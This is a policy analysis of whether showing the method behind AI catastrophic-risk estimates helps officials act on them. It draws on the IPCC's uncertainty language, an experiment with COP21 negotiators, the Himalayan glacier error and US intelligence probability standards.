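# Whether showing the method makes decision makers act on AI risk estimates

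## What does it mean to show the method, and to act on an estimate?

Researchers, companies and governments publish estimates of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause serious harm, but they disagree about how much of their method to show. Some think officials and engineers act on a number only when they can see how it was reached. Others think publishing the method gives opponents material for objections and so delays the decision.

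A probabilistic risk estimate gives the likelihood of a harm as a number, a range, or a phrase with a fixed meaning, such as "very likely". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. The same month the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, launched a dashboard of disaster forecasts from four leading AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, at 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030 and 6 per cent by the end of 2050. The press repeated Hubinger's figure without any working, while the dashboard showed much of the working behind its figures.

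### Five things an author can show

"Showing the method" can mean publishing any of five things, and people who argue about transparency often have different ones in mind.

The easiest parts of the method to publish are the range around an estimate and the author's confidence in it. The dashboard's 6 per cent is the median of four forecasts, which range from 1.5 per cent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Human experts who answered a similar question a few months earlier gave 2 per cent. Such a range covers only part of the uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the quantity itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence. Forecasts from four models that rely on the same thin evidence could agree closely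 and still deserve little confidence.

Showing the method also includes giving the reasoning and assumptions behind an estimate. In advice to writers for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) asked them to say which considerations matter most to the conclusion, how confident they are in each major claim, and what support they have for it. Each model on the dashboard submits its probabilities with a short rationale and the main sources it used, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

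An author can also publish the data and the model so that a reader can rerun the calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a calculation for harms that AI makes easier. It splits a scenario into the frequency of attempts, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the resulting damage. Experts estimate these parts, and a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' distributions to calculate a range for expected yearly damage.

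The fourth thing is the forecaster's track record. The Forecasting Research Institute defends its use of AI forecasters partly by citing ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting accuracy. In July 2026, an AI model matched the test scores of superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records. That result is evidence about the forecaster, but only indirect evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for 2050, which nobody can score yet.

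The last is outside review. Murray and colleagues name twenty advisers and reviewers, and add that their help "does not imply endorsement of the paper or its findings". So a list of reviewers shows that people looked at the work, but not what they thought of it unless the reviews are also published.

An estimate can have any of these without the others. A forecaster with an excellent record may give no reasons, and an elaborate model may have no record. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that models of catastrophic AI risk have no record because the events have not happened, so there is nothing to test the predictions against.

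### Five stages of uptake

"Acting on" an estimate is just as vague. Uptake here means how far an estimate gets through five stages: a decision maker notices it, believes it, cites it, writes it into a rule, and changes a decision because of it.

Hubinger's figure clearly reached the first. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), by an economics columnist, describes how the post brought the term "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, into the mainstream. Harford doubts that trading these figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulation.

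People can believe that AI is risky without having any decision to make about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys in which most local officials in the United States expected AI to create significant risks for society over the coming decades. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023. Yet 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to make any AI-related decision in the next few years.

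An estimate has been cited, but not necessarily acted on, when, for example, a university refers to it in a comment on a proposed AI rule and the agency discusses the comment in its reply. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 such comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They also report a result from Love, who studied 854 federal rules of all kinds from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the rule's binding text did not change. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record they can defend in court. If that is right, a citation is weak evidence that anyone acted on the estimate.

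A rule can use the language of risk assessment without specifying a probability. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic risk", which Jackson and colleagues describe as risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable.

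The final stage is a decision that would have gone the other way without the estimate, such as a developer holding back a model or a governor signing a bill. Estimates did not reach this stage with SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. Warnings about mass casualties had reached Governor Gavin Newsom, but he vetoed the bill and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

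Scholars of public policy have used ladders like this since at least 1980, when Knott and Wildavsky proposed one with seven rungs. *Knowledge in process?*, a study of epidemiology and local health policy, compares that ladder with a scheme that sorts use by purpose, and finds that symbolic use has no obvious place on the ladder. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a choice already made, which an official can do without believing the research. *Pathways to “Evidence-Informed” Policy and Practice* also warns that stage models can make policymaking look more logical and linear than it is. The five stages are best read as a list of things to check for, since an estimate may skip some of them.

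### How openness could help, and how it could hurt

The first reason to show the method is that readers can then see whether an estimate came from a well-understood procedure or a guess, and a sceptical engineer can test it. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that people who hear a probability from an expert assume that such a procedure produced it, because that is true of most probabilities they meet, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds. Valentine gives the example of a financial adviser who puts the chance of a portfolio going bust at 0.05 per cent and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

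Showing the method may also help an official who has to defend a decision afterwards. Explaining the steps and who checked them is a better answer to a parliamentary committee or a judge than "an expert told me 6 per cent". *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) offers some experimental support for a narrow version of this. It found that people judging a forecast in hindsight tended to blame the forecaster less when the forecast had been a range.

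Showing the method also lets officials check whether an estimate fits their problem. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The forecast could have been accurate and still useless to them. AI risk estimates can fail in the same way. A regulator choosing between two safeguards needs to know which step of an attack each one blocks, and a single overall probability does not show that. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), one of the main advantages of quantitative models is that the modeller can break an estimate into steps, find the one where AI adds most to the danger, and put the mitigation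 there. The paper adds that such methods are only as valid as their assumptions.

The case against openness starts with those assumptions. Jackson and colleagues list some that a model of AI-assisted attacks needs: how often attackers try, how much expertise each step takes, how well defences work, and how far an AI model's abilities carry over into real operations. Each is open to dispute, and so are the links between them. The number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. An opponent doesn't need a rival estimate and can simply question a few of these in public. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that industries used calls for more evidence in this way to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels, and they worry about the same pattern in AI.

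When an estimate is a range, readers can pick the end they like. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (*Seeing What You Want to See*, 2017) showed in two studies that people's motives and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought were likely. Skill with numbers did not remove the effect, but the effect shrank when the researchers made the correct reading clear. This suggests that the problem comes at least partly from presenting ranges without explaining how to read them.

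The European Food Safety Authority's *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, drawing on the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff, warns that too many badly chosen facts make readers disengage or turn hostile. It also warns that people reject facts when they suspect somebody has filtered them. Both warnings can apply to a single document, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

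Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, accepts that strict norms of evidence let people with very different starting points agree, but argues that these norms may work too slowly for AI. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, but Cotra dates a scientific consensus to roughly eighty years later.

Suppose two estimates give the same number but only one shows its method. If the openness view is right, we would expect the documented estimate to be used more, especially in rules and decisions that somebody has to sign, and officials who reject the other to complain that they could not tell where it came from. If the delay view is right, we would expect the documented estimate to attract more objections, opponents and supporters to quote opposite ends of its range, and the decision to come later or never.

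The views also differ on whether leaving out the method protects an estimate from criticism. On the delay view, an author who publishes a bare number gives critics less to dispute. The reception of Hubinger's figure is weak evidence against that, since it is a single episode on social media. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, attacked the figure precisely because it had no data behind it, and Valentine describes critics who accuse researchers at AI companies of pretending to have a hard scientific model. Without a method to dispute, critics disputed the author's standing to give a number at all.

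### A worked example

The example that follows is invented, and its figures are round for convenience. A government is considering a precaution that costs 1 billion and would prevent a loss of 500 billion. If the government simply compares expected costs, the precaution pays whenever the probability of the loss is above

1 ÷ 500 = 0.2 per cent.

An analyst breaks the loss into three steps. The chance that a capable group attempts an attack with an AI model is 0.2. If a group attempts it, the chance that the model gives enough help is 0.3. If the model does, the chance that defences fail is 0.1. The estimate is

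0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

That is three times the break-even figure. The expected loss is 3 billion and the precaution costs 1 billion, so the government should buy it.

Suppose a critic says that the analyst has overstated how often groups would try, and that the first factor should be half as large. The critic may well be right. The estimate then falls to 0.3 per cent and the expected loss to 1.5 billion, and the precaution is still worth its cost. If another critic shows that the second factor should also be halved, the estimate falls to 0.15 per cent and the expected loss to 0.75 billion, and the precaution is no longer worth its cost.

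A decision-relevant objection is one that, if right, would move an estimate far enough to change the decision. Here, it would have to cut the estimate to less than a third. Halving one factor isn't enough, and an opponent who holds up the decision on that ground alone is nitpicking, even if the point is good science. But the two halvings together cut the estimate to a quarter, which reverses the decision, so an official can't fairly dismiss criticisms one at a time.

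Whether an objection changes the decision also depends on which way it moves the estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. If the analyst had made that mistake, correcting it would raise the estimate, because steps that tend to succeed together make the whole chain more likely than the simple product of their probabilities. The government would still buy the precaution, even though the objection sounds fundamental. If the precaution cost 4 billion, the same objection could determine whether the government bought it.

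The example also shows how a range can be quoted selectively. If each factor could be half or double its stated value, the extremes are 0.075 per cent and 4.8 per cent, and the break-even line lies between them. An opponent can accurately quote the bottom figure and a supporter the top one. Neither quotation shows that the bottom figure requires all three stated values to be too high at once.

An official given only the figure of 0.6 per cent could see that it is three times the threshold for acting, but could not tell whether a given criticism would change it by a factor of two or of ten. That is perhaps the best argument for showing the steps. But it assumes that the official knows the threshold, and few people in AI policy have worked out the cost of a precaution or the size of the loss well enough to set one.

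Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, discusses the American presidential election of 2000. The certified result in Florida put George W. Bush ahead by 537 votes, while machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots as blank or doubly marked. Sarewitz argues that the same flaws no doubt exist in every election, and that they became important in this one because the margin was so small and the stakes so high. A court decision, rather than better counting, ended the dispute 36 days after the vote.

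### Why the evidence is thin

A direct test of the two views would give some decision makers an estimate with its method and others only the number, then compare who acts. Almost nobody can do this with real decisions, so researchers measure something related. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which people with a background in machine learning rated statements about AI before and after a short reading. The readings did not change their answers significantly. But the survey measured beliefs after a few minutes, and an official who has to make a decision may read quite differently.

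Other experiments measure only stated choices. *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations* reports a trial undertaken because the researchers found little evidence on whether disclosing uncertainty changes people's health decisions, as opposed to their feelings about the advice. The trial's recommendations were hypothetical too. Experiments with officials in climate policy and intelligence recruit more relevant people, but still mostly use invented cases.

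Real decisions have many causes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of an estimate. A legislature that passes an AI law may have seen a published estimate, but also a scandal, a lobbying campaign and an election. Tran and colleagues review attempts to trace the influence of public comments by computer analysis of large text collections, and these find at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. Shafer, writing about climate information in *Defining Utilization*, argues more generally that the effect of information on a problem is especially hard to credit to its source. Comparing documented estimates with undocumented ones doesn't solve this, because organisations that can afford to publish a full model usually also have better access to officials.

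## What has the IPCC learned about telling governments how sure it is?

Climate science has the longest record of showing governments the method behind an estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists read the published literature and write reports in cycles of about seven years. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts, and the ways to cut emissions. The seventh cycle began in 2023.

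An IPCC finding comes with much more information about how it was reached than most AI risk estimates do. The authors rate how certain the finding is and describe the evidence for it in the underlying chapter. The IPCC puts the data for its tables and figures on its website. Once governments have accepted a report, the IPCC also publishes every outside reviewer's comments with the authors' replies.

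### Two scales for certainty

The IPCC first gave its authors rules for wording uncertainty in its third assessment, published in 2001. For the fourth, in 2007, each working group could choose among several approaches. The current rules come from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, November 2010), which set out one system with two scales for all three groups. Authors mostly use one scale or the other for a given finding.

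The likelihood scale is the IPCC's calibrated language, a set of fixed phrases tied to ranges of probability.

| Phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100 per cent), "more likely than not" (above 50 per cent) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 per cent). The ranges deliberately overlap and have fuzzy boundaries. An outcome with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the most informative wording. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

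The scale is coarse at the bottom, which matters for rare disasters. For example, the invented precaution pays for itself once the chance of a loss passes 0.2 per cent. Estimates of 0.15 and 0.6 per cent fall on opposite sides of that line, yet both count as "exceptionally unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues partly allow for this by preferring a numerical range or a full probability distribution wherever the evidence supports one, and by encouraging authors to report on unlikely outcomes with large consequences.

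The confidence scale rates the evidence behind a finding, which is elsewhere called analytic confidence. Authors judge the evidence to be limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies to be low, medium or high. They combine the two judgements into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. They have no formula for this step, so two teams could reach different levels from the same pair of judgements. The levels aren't probabilities, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50 per cent chance of being right.

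How much authors may claim depends on how much they know. If they can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they should describe the evidence and agreement without giving a confidence level. If they know the direction but not the size, they can state their confidence in the direction. They should give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they need not state the confidence. So "very likely" on its own in an IPCC report implies that the evidence is good, which readers who don't know the rule will miss.

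Authors must also write what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement and explains how the team got from them to its rating. The note also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. One remedy it offers is for each author to write down a private judgement before the discussion starts.

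The seventh assessment was still using these rules in February 2026. *Background material*, a briefing by Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) for an IPCC workshop on methods, refers participants to the 2010 note. The workshop could lead to changes, since the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025) listed stronger uncertainty assessments among the workshop's aims. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues propose an updated framework for judging how well past policies worked. They argue that the current rules are hard to apply and that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement where a repeatable process would be better. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, is a co-author.

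### What readers take the words to mean

The IPCC had not tested its phrases on readers when it adopted them. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University in New York, and colleagues tested them in three studies. In 2009 they gave American volunteers sentences from the fourth assessment and asked what probability the authors had in mind. For both "very likely" and "very unlikely", the volunteers gave probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, even when they had the official conversion table in front of them.

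A second study, published in 2012, found the same drift, as well as large differences between readers that correlated with their politics and their views on climate change. The third, in 2014, used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and the pattern held nearly everywhere.

All three studies also tested printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)". This brought readers' estimates closer to the official ranges and made neighbouring phrases easier to tell apart. In the 2012 study the improvement did not depend on the reader's politics. In the 2014 study adding the numbers also made interpretations in different languages more alike.

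Giving readers a table of what the words meant did little, while putting the same numbers in the sentence helped, probably because the table takes more effort to use. Readers have to suspect that an ordinary word has a technical meaning before they look it up, and most people think they already know what "likely" means. The IPCC had published its method, in the sense that the table defined its words, but many readers still answered as though they didn't have the table. The IPCC's summaries still mostly define the phrases in a footnote.

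In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues instead fitted the ranges to the readers. They used answers from more than 300 Americans in the 24-country study, who had given a lowest, a highest and a best number for each of four phrases, each shown on its own.

They built two vocabularies from these answers, each with a different method. The simpler method plots everyone's best numbers for neighbouring phrases and puts the boundary where the curves cross. The membership-function method uses all three numbers to work out how well each probability fits each phrase, and puts the boundary where the next phrase starts to fit better. They then checked both vocabularies, and the IPCC's own, against the answers of British and Australian readers who had seen the phrases in eight IPCC sentences.

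| | IPCC | Best-number method | Membership-function method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| British answers inside the range | 27% | 44% | 50% |
| Australian answers inside the range | 25% | 41% | 45% |

Only about a quarter of answers fell inside the IPCC's ranges, although these readers too had the IPCC's table. The vocabularies built from readers' own usage did much better, but some of the gain comes from their wider ranges. "Very likely" covers 10 percentage points in the IPCC's version and 25 or 35 in the others. A phrase that can mean anything from 75 to 100 per cent is easier to understand correctly, but less useful to an official who needs to know whether the chance is 76 or 96 per cent.

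Even with the best vocabulary, at least half the readers interpreted the phrases as falling outside the intended range. Ho and colleagues recommend giving the phrase and the number together, with a narrower range where the evidence allows it. They found a similar problem among intelligence analysts, whose own use of the phrases differed from the official meanings.

These studies measured how people understood a sentence, and most of the participants were members of the public. A climate negotiator who has read IPCC summaries for years may know what the IPCC means by its uncertainty terms. But negotiators already hold a view, which is a different problem.

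### What negotiators did with the forecasts

The 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, COP21, gave researchers a rare chance to test decision makers. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes interviews there with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries. About half were active negotiators, and eight of those led their country's delegation.

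The researchers asked each person to assume that all countries would make their pledged emission cuts, and then to give the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2 and 3°C, between 3 and 4°C, or above 4°C. Respondents put most weight on 2 to 3°C. The median probability for staying below 2°C was 8 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100 per cent, so the researchers rescaled the rest.

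The interviewers then showed them one possible path for global emissions, roughly flat through the century, and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. Each person saw one of three displays, chosen at random. All three had a box covering the middle 90 per cent of the predictions, with a line at the mean. One display showed only this, another added a dot for each model whose prediction fell outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model. The policymakers then gave their four probabilities again, assuming that emissions would follow this path.

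About 19 per cent of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61 per cent moved towards them, and 18 per cent did not change any of their four answers. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of four probabilities by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root, so identical sets score 0 and the most different possible sets score about 1.4. On average, the policymakers' first answers were 0.41 from the models' forecasts and their second answers were 0.32 away, so the gap shrank by only about a fifth. The second answers were closer to the policymakers' own first answers, at a distance of 0.21.

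It is less clear whether this was a mistake. In the manuscript version, Bosetti and colleagues call adopting the forecasts the rational response for anyone without private information about the models. In the milder journal version, they acknowledge that people who know of controversies over the forecasts could reasonably give more weight to their own views. But the second question also told people what emissions to assume, and removing that large source of doubt would probably have changed answers a fair amount by itself.

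Negotiators moved least toward the models, although they had started from much the same beliefs as the other policymakers. Within any one temperature range, they were about 13 percentage points less likely than the other policymakers to end up closer to the models than they had begun, or 11 points after adjusting for age, education and similar factors. When the researchers measured the distance over all four ranges at once, the difference was small, and it was not statistically significant after the same adjustment.

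Bosetti and colleagues suggest that confidence is part of the explanation. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a seven-point scale, lowered the chance of moving closer to the forecasts by about 4 percentage points. But negotiators stayed far from the forecasts whether they were confident or not, and may have been protecting their country's position, consciously or otherwise. The researchers add that some people may have ignored the emissions path they were told to assume and repeated how much warming they expected.

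Showing more of the method did help. Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were about 16 percentage points more likely to move closer to the forecasts in a given temperature range than those who saw only the box. The estimate ranges from 12 to 19 points depending on how the researchers treated the data. Adding dots only for the outlying models made no difference.

The result comes from only about 70 viewers per display. The gain did not appear for warming above 4°C, the range that matters most for catastrophic outcomes, and it was not statistically significant on the measure covering all four ranges. The policymakers also did not find the fullest display more credible. They rated it slightly more informative, at 5.0 out of 7 against 4.6 for the plain box, but that difference could easily be chance.

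In May 2016 the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment in Rotterdam with 113 business students, who had prepared for months to play national delegates in a simulated negotiation. The students' initial beliefs were similar to the policymakers'. After seeing the forecasts, 25 per cent adopted the models' figures almost exactly. Among people shown the plain box, students were about 21 percentage points more likely than policymakers to move their beliefs closer to the models' forecasts.

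The fullest display gave the students no further gain, perhaps because they had already moved so far that they had little room to move further. Bosetti and colleagues conclude that designers should test displays on the people who will use them, which seems right. But the evidence that the two groups respond differently to the displays is weaker than it looks, because the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard in the main analysis.

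People presenting AI risk estimates to officials could show the separate estimates as well as the summary, as the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard already does. Judging by the evidence from Paris, this might move officials' views somewhat closer to the forecast, but most would still rely mainly on what they thought before.

Nobody in the experiment had to make a decision. *Communication*, a commentary on the study, leaves open whether a better display could change what policymakers do as well as what they think. At the Paris conference, knowing what a delegate believed about warming would not have told anyone how that delegate would vote. Governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C", while the median policymaker in the sample gave the existing pledges an 8 per cent chance of keeping it below 2°C. These are compatible, because a goal isn't a forecast, and a gloomy forecast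 may be a reason to set a strict goal.

### Settling objections before publication

The IPCC tries to persuade governments by involving them in writing the text, as well as through wording and displays. Skea and colleagues describe the procedure. A report takes three or four years. Outside experts review the first full draft. Experts and governments then review the second, along with a draft of the short Summary for Policymakers, and governments comment once more on the final summary. Authors must answer every comment, either accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it. Two or three review editors for each chapter check that the authors have considered the comments.

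The governments then meet to accept or reject the long report as a whole, but they negotiate and approve the summary line by line. They try to decide by consensus and, according to Skea and colleagues, have almost always succeeded. If the negotiated wording no longer quite matches the chapters, authors may revise the chapters slightly, which IPCC insiders call "trickle-back".

A government that doubts an IPCC finding has several chances to object before publication, and must do so in front of other governments and scientists who can answer. By contrast, anyone can criticize an ordinary scientific paper after it appears, and its authors may never reply. Once a government has approved a sentence, it can hardly claim later that it never accepted the finding. *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action*, an opinion piece on the news site Science Business, similarly defends the arrangement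 on the grounds that politicians who feel they own the text are more likely to act on it. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing approved summaries with unapproved ones. Approval doesn't oblige a government to do anything.

The procedure also lets delegates contest any word, even when the objection would not change what a government ought to do. In the same opinion piece, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, one of the IPCC's vice-chairs, worries that some fundamental scientific terms have dropped out of the outlines for the seventh assessment or play a smaller part than before.

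Because the IPCC works by consensus, governments can also slow its work. Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without a date for the seventh assessment's three main reports. Some governments want all three in 2028 to inform the next global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's regular review of progress. Others prefer to spread them over 2028 and 2029 and object to what they see as politicising the science. The delegates got as far as four possible timetables. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), this was the sixth meeting in a row without agreement on the timetable. In an online session in early December, governments agreed a budget that lets work continue into 2027 but put off the timetable again.

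This gives only limited support to the view that openness causes delay. Governments disagree about when the reports should appear and which negotiations they should inform, and they could hold up the timetable without questioning any probability or method. The delay comes from sharing control with governments, not from publishing the methods. A body that estimated AI risks could publish everything and still set its own publication dates, though it would give up whatever commitment line-by-line approval creates.

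### The glacier error

Governments check the summary much more closely than the chapters, and the IPCC's best-known mistake was in a chapter. The 2007 volume on impacts put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high" if warming went on at its current rate. Glaciologists knew that so much ice could not melt that fast.

The authors had taken the date from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors had not adequately addressed their comments. In January 2010, after weeks of press coverage, the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

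The affair gives some support to both sides of the argument about openness. Critics could expose the error because the chapter named its source, which gave opponents of climate policy material they would not otherwise have had. But the citation also let the IPCC see exactly what had gone wrong and correct one paragraph without reopening the rest. The strong language did more harm than the citation, because a probability term made a figure from a magazine sound like the result of an assessment.

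The objection did not matter for most of the decisions governments were making, because the claim was not in the Summary for Policymakers and the case for cutting emissions did not depend on it. The objection would have mattered to somebody planning water supplies in northern India. Critics still treated it as a reason to doubt the whole report.

In March 2010 the United Nations secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its report that August, the council's committee judged the assessment process successful overall but criticised the impacts volume for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them, some of which were so vague that they would be hard to refute. It recommended that all the working groups use a common scale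 for the state of the evidence, that authors give numerical probabilities only where the evidence is sufficient, and that they explain how they arrived at each rating.

The 2010 guidance note takes up the review's main points. Under the previous rules, "high confidence" had meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which encouraged authors to put odds on vague statements. The new note no longer defined confidence in terms of odds, and it made the traceable account a standard requirement. The review was not the only reason for these changes, since the scientists who drafted the note had met in California on 6 and 7 July, some weeks before the committee reported. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), that meeting was meant to separate the different measures of certainty more clearly and get all the working groups to apply them consistently.

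The IPCC revised its wider procedures in 2010 and 2011 and has not made a major revision since. It adopted a policy on conflicts of interest, a procedure for correcting errors, and an executive committee that can take urgent decisions between meetings of governments. The glacier date came from a source outside the scientific journals. Authors may still use such sources, but the procedures now explicitly require them to check their quality.

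It is hard to tell whether all this made governments readier to use the reports, but the exposed glacier error did not stop them from using the Fourth Assessment Report, which contained it. In December 2010, eleven months after the IPCC admitted the mistake, governments meeting in Cancún agreed to aim to keep warming below 2°C, and their decision cited the report as documenting the need for deep cuts in emissions. By then they had negotiated over its findings for three years, and the citation may have recorded a choice they had already made.

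## What do intelligence officials do with stated probabilities and confidence?

Intelligence agencies had trouble with words like "likely" decades before the IPCC did. In a March 1951 estimate, American analysts told policymakers that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

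In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls asking the other board members what probability they had meant by a sentence they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that tied five phrases to odds. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12. They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that the table gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning. Kent thought they had a point about the readers, and gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's survey from the same period, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, suggests that the poets were also partly right about the precision. It found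 general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about most other terms.

Statements of confidence have also caused confusion. In October 2002 American agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its missile, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The judgement was wrong, and Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that it was also unclear. It could have meant that the claim was about 90 per cent likely to be true, or that the odds were nearer 60 per cent and most analysts agreed on that. Few people inside or outside government asked which. Michael Morell, later deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

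### The American standard

In 2004 Congress required US intelligence agencies to explain the uncertainty in their judgements. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the director approved again in June 2023, according to the agencies' public page on the *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive requires analysts who state a likelihood to choose from a fixed scale.

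| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |

Unlike the IPCC's bands, these share only their endpoints, so "likely" excludes a 90 per cent chance. The scale's lowest value is 1 per cent, so it has no phrase for the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 0.47 per cent for an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030.

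Analysts may also give a confidence level, such as "high confidence", for the basis of a judgement, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. A National Intelligence University paper on confidence levels (2024), which reviews the record up to April 2019, traces this rule to complaints from senior readers that sentences combining the two confused them. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told writers of the President's Daily Brief to separate them, and the rule entered the directive in 2015.

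The rule didn't end the confusion, because the directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. According to the university's paper, the agencies agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them, and most products seemed to use "moderate" by default.

The directive also requires analysts to describe how good their sources are and to separate what the sources report from what the analysts assume. When an argument depends on one assumption, which the directive calls a "linchpin", they should say so and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, list signs that would change their minds. A report that follows the directive therefore gives officials the uncertainty, the reasoning and the assumptions, but not the forecaster's track record.

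*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could agree on how well a report met these standards. Fifteen humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays trained for two hours on a slightly shortened version of ODNI's scoring guide, then each scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 is poor, a single rater's scores reached only 0.37. The average of three raters reached 0.61, which counts as good, and the average of all fifteen reached 0.90.

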